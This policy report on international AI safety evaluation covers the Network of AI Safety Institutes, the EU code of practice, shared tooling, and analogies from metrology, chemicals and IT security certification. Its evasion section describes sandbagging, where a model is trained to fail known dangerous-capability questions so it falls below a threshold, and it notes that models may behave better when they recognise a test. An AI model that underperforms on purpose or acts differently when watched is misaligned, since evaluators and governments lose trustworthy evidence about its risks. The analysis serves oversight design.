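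NIST has since gone beyond advice on existing tests, releasing a draft framework in August 2026 to help organisations build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". So the agency whose practices the Network follows most closely is also encouraging evaluators to write different tests.

### The EU's code of practice

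The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is addressed to developers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, with powers to request information, obtain access to models and recall them.

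The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover between five and fifteen companies. These companies' evaluations must have internal validity (no flaws in the method that could undermine the results) and external validity, and others must be able to reproduce them. The Network's guidance has the same aims and cites these requirements.

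The code is stricter than the Network's advice on elicitation. A developer must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the relevant malicious users could, and must give the model the tools and scaffolding it is likely to have in use. The Network lets evaluators decide how far to go based on their purpose. An evaluator interested in ordinary users could follow its advice with only a basic prompt, but a developer who assessed the risk of a cyberattack that way would not comply with the code.

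Automated tests also have a smaller role under the code. Developers can use them for "lighter-touch" checks during development without meeting the full standard of rigour. Before release, developers must carry out a full assessment, which may include benchmarks but must also include open-ended testing. Testers need adequate time, which means at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, they also need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Neither of the Network's documents sets any requirements for access.

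The developer must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. It can go without them if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Even this code sets no common thresholds. Each company defines its own levels of risk and justifies the level it will accept. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. Two companies could therefore get the same result, make different decisions, and both comply with the code.

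| Document | Written for | Force | Agents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Advice | Excluded | Keep full logs |
| CAISI draft, January 2026 | Developers, users of AI and outside evaluators | Voluntary | Included | Consider publishing item-level results |
| EU code, July 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Included where relevant to the risk or expected use | Report to the AI Office before release |

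The code requires developers, when they list possible risks, to consider relevant information from initiatives such as the Network, if the AI Office has endorsed the initiative for this purpose. When the code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's minimum standard might indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. If so, some of the Network's influence may come through European law.

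### Shared software

Institutes can also align their testing without a formal agreement by using the same software. The most important example is UK AISI's Inspect, which is open-source, so anyone can read, use and change its code. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that puts them to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Inspect also handles errors, records what happened during the test, and comes with many public benchmarks.

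Because the parts are separate, an institute can replace one and keep the others. For instance, it could write its own questions and mark them with the scorer the British use. A common scorer would have removed one cause of the gap in mathematics scores in the pilot.

Institutes that use Inspect have to choose for themselves which prompt to use, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. The Network also recommends Singapore's Moonshot, which does a similar job, and members present the two as alternatives. An institute using Inspect and another using Moonshot would still need to check that they mark answers the same way.

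Other shared resources are less formal. The Network's guidance refers evaluators to a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing the logs of AI tests. At the Seoul meeting in July, UK AISI presented its new Engineering Playbook to the other members.

UK AISI maintains Inspect, so institutes that rely on it depend on British decisions about its development. If they had to, they could copy the code and maintain it themselves. They have no such fallback when they depend on another country for access to an unreleased model.

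### How far the members have come

Of the five levels of interoperability, the members have made the most progress on shared methods, mainly for automated tests of what a model can do. They have not yet fully agreed even on vocabulary. CAISI's draft uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". The EU's code uses "model elicitation" for work that should reveal the full range of a model's abilities, but under the Network's glossary, elicitation does not always aim for the upper limit. Two testers could therefore both report that they had properly elicited a model's abilities and mean different things.

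Institutes that want comparable results still have to arrange them case by case. Before the hacking tests of July 2025, for example, the British, Australian and EU bodies agreed on a common baseline. The new guidance should make differences easier to explain afterwards, because a second institute could reconstruct a test from its logs, settings and version numbers. However, members are not required to share these records.

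The Network's documents contain no agreement to accept another country's results and no test that every member must run. The EU's code leaves a little more room for recognizing foreign evaluations, because it defines an independent outside evaluator by its separation from the developer and does not mention nationality. A developer might therefore be able to use a British evaluation to meet a European requirement, but only if the AI Office were satisfied with it, which the code does not guarantee.

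## Should there be a single international evaluation standard?

In November 2026, Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, promised to develop and follow common technical standards for advanced models. The companies also agreed to permit some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these commitments. The signatories argue in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that models and their risks cross borders, so no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone.

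Hardly anyone who writes about the institutes disputes the need for common evaluation practice, but writers disagree over how similar the tests should be. Few have called for a single standard in the strict sense of identical tests and thresholds everywhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest. He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to write standards for the most advanced models and check that countries and companies comply. He expects it to grow out of the institutes' work. In his account, the institutes have a standard once they agree on the best way to test for a risk and their governments write that method into domestic rules. He points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

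Other researchers also want the institutes to cooperate, but they worry that fixed tests would keep a young science from developing or leave every institute with the same weaknesses.

### Cost

Every extra test takes up a developer's staff time and may delay a release. CSIS argues that making companies prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively costly. Microsoft, which would gain from fewer tests, supported that analysis. Belfield expects companies to object to supplying slightly different information in a dozen ways or waiting for many rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. At worst, they might have to train a model more than once to satisfy different regimes.

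*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American laws and regulations, and says that firms are unsure which rules to follow. Small companies have fewer people to deal with these rules. *Position* (2026), which calls for a shared format for reporting AI risks, argues that one reusable document would make it easier for small companies to enter the market.

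So far, though, few government institutes test unreleased models. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the American and British institutes access to models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Since only these two institutes have such access, the cost argument is mostly about what would happen if the other members asked for it too.

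Time would probably be a tighter constraint than money. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. The EU's code sets a minimum of 20 working days for most tests. If ten institutes each took that long and worked one after another, the developer would wait 200 working days, or about nine months. If they all worked at once, the developer would have to support ten teams at the same time.

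It is also useful for more than one institute to test the same model. In the Network's pilot, Singapore's team found the fault behind its low mathematics score because two other teams had tested the same model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, says that duplication can be important in a young field and that several institutes should scrutinise some results. Even when a second test gives the same answer, it provides evidence that the first tester did not make a mistake.

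Mutual recognition could save most of the money and keep some of the checking. Institutes would normally accept each other's results and repeat a test only when they had doubts or the stakes were high. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes this kind of recognition for AI safety rules, and periodic reviews to keep them up to date.

If the Network's ten members made these agreements in pairs, they would need

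10 × 9 / 2 = 45

of them, and an eleventh member would have to negotiate ten more. A single common agreement would replace all 45, and a new member would only have to sign it. The difference is smaller if the British and American institutes remain the only ones with early access to most models, since only 17 of the 45 pairs include either of them. A common agreement is also harder to reach. Any two willing members can sign a bilateral agreement, but a common one needs terms that all ten accept, and CSIS warned that decisions by consensus could make it hard for the Network to act.

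Members of an agreement to recognize each other's results would not all need to run the same test. They could accept results from any institute that proves its competence and documents its work, as technical bodies in several other fields do. The cost of repeating tests is therefore a good reason for recognition, but a much weaker reason for making every institute run the same test.

### Comparability

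A shared threshold is of little use unless every institute measures the same thing. Suppose governments agree to act when a model can solve half of a set of expert-level virology problems. If each institute writes its own problems, one may judge a model dangerous while another considers it safe, even if neither has made a mistake.

Developers increasingly defend their models with "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that the evidence in these cases is hard to verify or reproduce because there are no standard evaluation methods. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, hope that joint work on evaluations will produce shared expectations about safety thresholds, which would help governments coordinate their oversight.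 *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues for common standards because the institutes differ. The British institute concentrates on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications, while the direction of the American one is uncertain, so without cooperation the oversight of advanced models could become fragmented.

A threshold combines a technical judgement about when a model has a dangerous ability with a political one about how much danger to accept. Adan and colleagues would leave the political judgement outside the Network. Thurnherr also thinks each country might rightly set its own risk thresholds, but wants the institutes to agree, based on evidence, on how likely a harmful event is and what its consequences would be. Both support closer alignment, but neither asks for a single score at which every government must act.

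The main objection is that nobody knows enough yet to choose the right tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) supports standards but argues that rigid ones could hold back a new and fast-changing field. Extra procedures might put off new evaluators and leave existing ones less room to experiment. Standards could also give people false confidence that the risks are under control.

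Researchers still disagree about basic terms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares two definitions of an uplift study. RAND's covers any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the British institute's covers only how malicious people might use AI to do harm. A trial of whether a chatbot helps nurses read scans would count only under RAND's definition. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) says that evaluations of every kind, from automated benchmarks to attacks by human experts, often begin before anyone has clearly stated what they are testing. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

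Faveri and colleagues describe a related dilemma for governments. New rules may improve on the old ones but make the system more complicated, while copying existing rules simplifies the system but entrenches any flaws in them.

Supporters of standards reply that the standards can be updated regularly. For example, Paskov and colleagues propose an EU task force of independent researchers that would revise its standards every twelve months, or sooner if qualified experts raised an alert. It would also identify evaluations for which standards do not improve safety. They admit that bureaucracy and the need for consensus could make the task force too slow. The Network's record supports this worry, since its members took 20 months from their first meeting to publish their first guidance.

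Updating the standard also makes it harder to compare models from different years. If the institutes replace a test every year, they can compare this year's models with last year's only if they run the old and new tests side by side for a while. The more often they update the standard, the more of this extra work they have to do.

Institutes could instead standardise the qualities of a good test and leave its content open. Paskov and colleagues want validity, reproducibility and "portability", meaning that different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own equipment. They also suggest rules on sample sizes and statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Such rules should stay useful longer than a list of chemistry questions. But two institutes could follow all of them and still have scores on different scales, so they need at least some tests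 in common to compare models.

### Evasion

If countries test AI systems differently, developers may choose the country with the easiest tests. Thurnherr fears a "race to the bottom" in which developers move to wherever safety standards are weakest, and Faveri and colleagues call the same practice venue shopping. Belfield says governments will want proof that other countries are not undercutting them.

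For now, most developers have little reason to relocate to avoid an institute's tests. Outside the European Union, they can refuse a test they dislike. The EU's rules apply to models sold in its market, so a developer could not avoid them by moving its headquarters.

That would change if institutes began to recognise one another's results. A developer could then have its model tested by the most lenient of the ten, and the other nine would have agreed to accept the result. This risk is a better argument for a common minimum standard than the fear that companies will relocate, because it exists even if no company moves. Members would need to set the minimum before they accepted each other's results, since a lenient institute would have little reason to become stricter afterwards.

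A little evidence suggests that developers don't always look for an easy test. ICFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* reports that some said they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. But this evidence is anecdotal and concerns voluntary testing, which gives developers free help finding flaws. They might choose differently if the tester could block a product's sale.

Developers can also make a test easier without changing countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to outside evaluators. A company that gives testers a few days and a heavily safeguarded version of its model will probably get a milder report than one that gives them a month and full access. Institutes would need common minimum terms for time and access, because identical questions would not solve this problem.

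A single test would give developers a different way to evade evaluation, because they would know exactly what to prepare for. Paskov and colleagues also warn that benchmarks may become less reliable as their questions leak into training data.

With dangerous abilities, a developer may want its model to do badly. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, cite research on "sandbagging", in which people prompt or train a model to hide certain abilities or aim for a particular score. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a set of dangerous chemistry questions, and institutes raise the alarm at 50 percent. The developer has seen a fifth of the questions and trains the model to fail them. If the model still answers 60 percent of the others, its score is

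0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

or 48 percent, just below the threshold. Under a single standard, all ten institutes would get the same misleading score. If each had its own private questions, a leak from one institute would leave the other nine with scores of about 60 percent.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. If every institute used the same fixed test for years, models would probably recognise it more easily than ten tests that keep changing.

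Supporters of a single standard can answer that institutes can share rules for writing a test without revealing its questions. Schools publish an exam's syllabus but keep the paper secret and write a new one every year. Institutes could similarly draw fresh questions from a large private pool. This would make cheating harder, but a leak from any institute with access to the whole pool would affect every institute that used it.

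### Blind spots

Thurnherr warns that institutes may create a "monoculture" if they share too much or avoid all duplication, because institutes that use the same method overlook the same things. She also worries about lock-in, since a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A model has a dangerous ability, and each of three institutes has a 0.3 probability of missing it. If their methods are fully independent, one institute's failure does not make another's more likely, and the probability that all three miss the ability is

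0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or about 1 in 37. If they use identical methods and always get identical results, the second and third tests add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.3.

Real institutes fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three share one outcome half the time and are independent otherwise. The probability that they all miss the ability is then

(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.027) ≈ 0.16

or about six times as high as with fully independent methods. In general, if *n* institutes each miss the ability with probability *p* and share one outcome a fraction *s* of the time, the probability that all of them miss it is *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *p*ⁿ.

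| How often the institutes share one outcome | All of 3 institutes miss it | All of 10 institutes miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.027 | 0.000006 |
| One fifth of the time | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Half the time | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Always | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A few institutes that work differently are more likely to catch a problem than many that work alike. If institutes share an outcome half the time, increasing their number from three to ten lowers the probability that they all miss a problem only from 0.16 to 0.15. Keeping three institutes but reducing the overlap from half to a fifth lowers it to 0.08.

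But different methods don't guarantee independence. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, a leading evaluation nonprofit, works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. Evaluators who read the same papers and use the same software may overlook the same things, even if they write their own questions. Nobody knows how much they overlook in common. The Network's joint exercises compared scores and did not count the dangerous abilities that every institute missed.

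A good argument for a single standard is that institutes that pool their best experts might produce a better test than any of them could alone. If the common test had a 0.15 probability of missing the ability, it would do slightly better than the three institutes that overlap half the time. To beat three fully independent institutes, it would need a probability below 0.027. Whether a single standard catches more therefore depends on how much pooling improves the test and how independent the institutes are.

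Independent tests also produce more false alarms. If the model is harmless and each of three institutes has a 0.1 probability of wrongly calling it dangerous, the probability that at least one does so is 0.1 with identical methods but

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

with independent ones. For a biological weapon, most governments would probably accept this, because a false alarm costs them some further testing and a missed danger could cost many lives. But they would need a way to find out which institute was right, so even institutes that test differently have to understand one another's methods.

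### Sovereignty and secrecy

Small institutes would gain the most from common tests. Kenya, for example, could use a biology test that it lacked the money and experts to build. Thurnherr argues that the British and American institutes would also benefit, because more partners could contribute to shared research.

But the countries that can afford to build the tests would probably also control them. CSIS recommended that members' influence in the Network be proportionate to the money, time and expertise they contribute, and expected this to favour the United States and the United Kingdom. It also wanted the United States to lead because common practices would mostly affect American companies. Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership, in which only countries with established institutes could vote, and suggested that the United States and the United Kingdom would probably have permanent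 places in the secretariat. The Network might run efficiently under either arrangement, but the resulting standard would tend to cover the dangers its richest members worry about.

The joint exercises showed that threats, languages and laws differ between countries. A single test in English could miss scams that work only in Swahili, or penalise a model for an answer that is legal in Canada. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests handling such differences in safety cases with modular templates, from which each country selects the parts it needs. Institutes could build tests the same way, with a common core and national additions, though someone would still have to decide what belongs in the core.

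Secrecy is harder to deal with. Thurnherr points out that criminals could use the institutes' elicitation methods, and that leaked results might show hostile groups which lines of research are promising. A leak becomes more likely as more institutes hold the details. If each institute independently has a 2 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 percent with two institutes and 18 percent with ten.

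Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes may want to share methods for testing national-security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence and have suitable security. Four of the Network's ten members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If only these four shared their methods, the other six might have to accept results from tests they could not inspect. A single standard for the most dangerous abilities therefore requires either telling every member how the tests work or asking some of them to trust the results.

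### What the British and American institutes could share

Thurnherr's paper contains the most detailed published proposal for handling this trade-off. She first asks whether sharing a piece of information with the Network would build trust, consensus or capacity, or bring some other benefit. If it would, she then asks whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone develop more capable AI or endanger national security.

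If the answer to both questions is no, the British and American institutes should share the information with the whole Network. If either answer is a clear yes, they should withhold it for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are uncertain, they should decide case by case.

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluations and risk management; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident |
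| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests on released models, including tests done before release |
| "High trust": withhold from the Network by default | Results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; companies' proprietary information, such as model parameters; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

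What institutes can safely share also depends on the level of detail and the timing. A summary of a cyber incident may be safe to share even when the full report would reveal a company's weaknesses to attackers. The results of a pre-release test move from "high trust" to the "gray area" when the developer releases the model.

Under this proposal, the British and American institutes would freely share general standards, such as which models to test and what to test them for. They would be more cautious about sharing detailed methods and results, which other institutes need to repeat a test or check its findings. The ten members could therefore agree on a general standard, but most of them could not verify how the two leading institutes had applied it.

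Thurnherr designed the proposal around British and American interests, and it looks less attractive to other countries. The other eight members would normally get pre-release results only after the model was available in their countries. She restricts sharing because developers might stop providing access if their secrets reached competitors, so requiring institutes to share everything could reduce the information they receive. She also expects the categories to need frequent revision, because the British and American institutes might lose their information advantage or gain the power to compel companies to cooperate.

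Adan and colleagues see the same risk to companies' cooperation, but want the Network to create formal, secure channels for exchanging information. They compare this to how the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, helps national financial intelligence units exchange information safely. Better security might allow institutes to move some items from "high trust" to the "gray area", though it would not remove companies' objections.

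### Dividing the work

Institutes could also avoid duplication by specialising. Belfield imagines one institute studying how models work internally while another studies whether those models help people acquire biological skills. He thinks this could be more efficient than having each institute spend a little on everything. CSIS suggested giving the American, British and Singaporean institutes more responsibility at first, with newer members such as Kenya and Australia contributing in narrower areas. *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists specialisation among the benefits of closer cooperation.

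Thurnherr and colleagues offer criteria for deciding who should build a test, including the expertise and model access it requires, the secrecy of the information, the urgency, and the builder's conflicts of interest. They argue that government institutes should themselves build a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. A study of whether a model helps novices use unclassified biological information mainly needs subject experts, so governments could pay several outside groups to develop versions of it. The paper recommends the same approach for some hacking tests, because plenty of expertise exists outside government.

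They also suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies might build and run the most critical tests for other institutes. This would limit how many people know the dangerous details and give smaller countries results they could not obtain themselves. But it would bring back the problem of blind spots. If nine institutes rely on a tenth that has a 0.3 probability of missing a dangerous ability, the whole Network has the same probability of missing it.

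A second institute with its own method would reduce this risk. In the example above, two fully independent testers would both miss the ability with a probability of 0.09. The Network could therefore assign two institutes, instead of one or ten, to test for the most dangerous abilities. Thurnherr and colleagues' advice on documentation would help the second institute. They note that outsiders can verify a test more easily if its builders document how they made it and follow established practice, or if other researchers have replicated it.

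### A common core with different methods on top

Most of these arguments support standardizing some parts of an evaluation and letting others vary. Under CSIS's "common measuring stick", for example, countries would share a scale but set their own limits. *Position* combines a common format for reporting risks with funding for the science of evaluation, since a standard form is only as useful as the measurements entered in it.

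The institutes could share a standard report format and a small set of reference tests. Each report would contain the details that evaluators should already record under the Network's guidance, plus how much time the testers had. Every institute would run the reference tests in exactly the same way, then use its own methods to look for dangers.

Reference tests would work like the standard weights used to check scales. Suppose two institutes run the same 400 harmless tasks on the same open-weight model and report success rates of 60 and 52 percent. They compare results task by task and find that the second institute's program was cutting off long answers. After the correction, both get 60 percent. Later they test a new model with their own private tasks and get 45 and 30 percent. They then have good reason to think the gap comes from the tasks or from how each team drew out the model's abilities,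 and not from the fault they already fixed. They can't be certain, because something that only their private tests use, such as a special tool, could also have gone wrong.

Leaks do less damage to tests that check whether two institutes measure the same thing. If a model has seen the reference questions in training, its score will rise at both institutes, but they can still compare results. They should not use that score to decide whether the model is safe. The tests also don't need dangerous content, so even members without intelligence ties could exchange every question and answer.

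Institutes would decide how much to standardise according to the risk. For common abilities in widely used models, they could share most of a test and save money. They should keep more of their methods separate for rare and catastrophic dangers, because an ability that all of them miss could do the most harm there. Developers would still face several tests but could give every institute the same basic information in one format.

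Some private evaluators already use AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about the circumstances of a test and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, used it to disclose how it had evaluated OpenAI's Astra before release, according to NPR. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio received four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The common format let readers see how rushed the test had been, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

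## How have other technical bodies made one country's test results count in another?

For decades, governments have accepted foreign calibration certificates, chemical safety studies and security certificates for IT products, even though their own officials did not supervise the work. National measurement institutes trust each other because they measure the same things and publish how much their results differ. Chemical regulators prescribe the tests and inspect the laboratories. IT security agencies recognised each other's certificates before making sure that the certificates meant the same thing in every country, and later had to narrow what they recognised.

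### Measurement: comparing results before recognising them

A national metrology institute keeps a country's most accurate measurement standards, and other laboratories check their instruments against those standards. In the United States, that institute is NIST, which also houses the American AI institute. If an exporter's scales were calibrated in one country, a customer in another needs some reason to trust the calibration certificate.

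The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up an arrangement called *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates*, which the directors of national measurement institutes began signing in Paris in October 1999. Under the arrangement, recognition starts with a "key comparison". A committee of specialists chooses comparisons that check the main techniques in its field, and the most capable institutes take part. They follow a specified procedure, and their results yield a reference value. An institute's "degree of equivalence" is its deviation from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that deviation.

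Suppose several institutes weigh the same metal cylinder, and the reference value is 0.02 mg above one kilogram. With invented results and uncertainties at the 95 percent level, two of the entries might look like this:

| Institute | Measured mass | Deviation from the reference value | Uncertainty of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg + 0.05 mg | +0.03 mg | 0.04 mg |
| B | 1 kg − 0.03 mg | −0.05 mg | 0.02 mg |

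Institute A is further from the reference value than it would like, but within its own uncertainty. B's deviation is two and a half times its uncertainty, so B has probably made a mistake or overstated its precision. Anyone can also compare the two directly. They differ by 0.08 mg, and if their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is

√(0.04² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.045 mg

The same arithmetic works on the three SQuAD 2.0 scores from the Network's pilot. With their simple average of 77.8 as the reference value, the British score deviates by −4.5 points, Singapore's by −0.3 and the American score by +4.9. The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, but their reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 combine to only 0.5. Those margins don't include the effect of the prompt, which was far larger than that of chance. Before other institutes could recognise such a score, they would have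 to agree on a prompt or include the choice of prompt in the uncertainty.

An average is a poor reference value for tests of dangerous abilities, though. CIPM describes its reference values as close to the true value but not necessarily the best estimate of it. That is reasonable when some institutes' results are too high and others' are too low. But weak elicitation mostly makes scores too low, because a bad prompt hides abilities far more often than it creates them. If two institutes miss a skill that a third draws out, the average will understate it. The institutes would do better to use the highest score that the others can confirm from the transcripts.

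Some institutes do not take part in the main comparisons. Regional organisations run their own, and a few institutes take part in both, which links the results. Suppose a large institute measures 0.01 mg above the reference value in the main comparison, and a smaller neighbour measures 0.03 mg above the large institute in a regional one. The neighbour is then 0.04 mg above the main reference value, with some extra uncertainty from the link. CIPM gives this result the same status as one from the main comparison. The Network could include its smaller members in the same way. If Kenya and the United Kingdom tested the same open-weight model, Kenya could relate its results to those of every institute that had already compared its results with the United Kingdom's.

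One good result does not prove that an institute works carefully every day, so each institute also needs a way to assure quality. It can have an accreditation body assess its quality system or choose another approach. Either way, it declares what it can measure and how precisely. Its regional organisation reviews the claim, and then a joint committee of the regions analyses it. Other institutes may visit to examine its procedures. Approved claims and their supporting data go into a public database, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA)* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the work.

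Directors who sign agree to recognise the comparison results and capabilities in the database. They have no obligation under national or international law, and they commit only their own institutes, not their countries' regulators. Each institute remains responsible for its own measurements and can leave on six months' notice. AI institutes could sign something similar without waiting for their parliaments, though a regulator such as the EU's AI Office would have to decide separately whether to accept the results.

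The CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA) began with 38 member states and two international organisations, and by January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). There were 106 signatories, and the other 152 institutes took part through them. The signatories would have needed 5,565 separate agreements to cover every pair. The arrangement still depends on institutes carrying out comparisons. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) counted almost 1,400 of them and more than 24,000 declared capabilities.

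The measurement institutes also had years of evidence before they promised anything. During the first official round of comparisons, they relied on provisional results from comparisons going back to about 1988. CIPM acknowledged that confidence in one another's measurements already existed "to a large extent". The Network's members, by contrast, have only three joint exercises to draw on, each with different models and tasks.

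Open-weight models would make good reference objects for AI institutes. Unlike the metal cylinders used as kilogram standards, they do not wear out, and every institute can have an exact copy. Deciding what to measure is harder. The kilogram has a definition that does not depend on any laboratory, but there is no unit for the ability to help with a cyberattack, and a model's score depends on the tasks, tools and budget used in the test. Of the five levels of interoperability, metrology needed comparable results before mutual recognition, but it did not need every institute to work in the same way.

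### Chemicals: prescribing the test and inspecting the laboratory

Around 1,000 new chemicals enter the market every year, according to the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Without an agreement, a company that sells a pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat its safety studies in each of them, which would be very expensive and use more laboratory animals.

Under the OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data, a company has each study done once, by a laboratory that follows two sets of rules. The OECD's Test Guidelines specify the method, for example how to test whether a substance irritates the skin. Its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover the quality and integrity of the data, including how the laboratory plans, records and reports the study. According to the OECD, if a study meets both sets of rules in one participating country, the others must accept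 it.

Governments monitor whether their laboratories follow good practice, and the OECD checks the governments' monitoring. A country outside the OECD joins as a provisional adherent and can become a full one once its national monitoring programme passes an OECD evaluation. Seven non-members now take part. Under this arrangement, foreign regulators can rely on one evaluation of a country's inspectors instead of visiting every laboratory themselves. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* also credits peer pressure among OECD members with helping to ensure they carry out what they agreed.

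The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year. The estimate draws on an April 2018 survey of governments and the biocide, industrial chemicals and pesticide industries, which the OECD ran to work out the costs and savings of its wider chemicals programme. The figure is useful as an order of magnitude, but it is several years old and depends on what participants reported, and companies that benefit from the system have little reason to understate its value.

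Governments must accept the data, but each still draws its own conclusions from them. Two countries can accept the same study and disagree about whether to allow the pesticide it tested. AI institutes could do the same by accepting one another's transcripts and grading them according to their own laws and thresholds. They came close to this in the February 2025 language tests, which Singapore ran and other institutes graded.

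Inspections could also help when tests must stay secret. An institute that tests AI models for biological weapons risks may be unable to show its questions to nine partners, but it could let a few inspectors with security clearance check whether it kept complete logs, followed its written method and reported the failures. The other members would then know more than they do now about how the test was run, though not whether its questions were good.

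The comparison with chemicals fails because the tests themselves differ. The OECD can publish its guidelines because knowing them doesn't help a manufacturer make a substance test as less toxic, whereas an AI developer can train its model on published questions. A guideline can also fix the dose of a chemical, and a more inventive laboratory would not get a more toxic result from the same dose. The results of testing an AI model depend heavily on the tester's ingenuity, and a guideline that fixed the number of prompts might have stopped UK AISI's team before it got the anthrax recipe.

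A chemical is identified by its composition and usually stays the same after testing, so a study done in Japan also applies to the same substance in Canada. An AI model, by contrast, may vary with the company that hosts it.

Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, countries had to agree on very detailed methods before they could recognize each other's results. The system is close to a single standard because it prescribes both the tests and the laboratory procedures, but each government sets its own thresholds.

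### IT security: a wide promise and a retreat

IT products resemble AI models more closely, since developers keep updating them and attackers look for weaknesses that the testers missed. The Common Criteria are a shared way of describing a product's security features and how thoroughly evaluators have examined them. Usually, a developer pays a laboratory to evaluate a product, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise this certificate within agreed limits.

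Evaluations are slow and expensive. In a 2004 press article archived by SecLists, an American official said an evaluation at Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. EALs run from 1 to 7 and reflect how much confidence a buyer can have in the results. Recognition spreads the cost over a larger market. The test laboratory atsec (2012) pointed out that a customer who requires an evaluation outside the arrangement has to bear the whole cost.

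Under the original arrangement of May 2000, members recognised certificates up to EAL 4. Critics doubted that these certificates were worth much. Alan Paller complained in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluators at the lower levels examined documents instead of the product.

atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) reported that some member countries had apparently also concluded they could no longer trust others' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. Its account is not neutral, because atsec makes money from evaluations and disliked the planned reform. But slides from the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012) describe a similar problem, in which EAL 4 might not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product. Evaluators could apply the same criteria and award the same level to two products after examining them with very different rigour.

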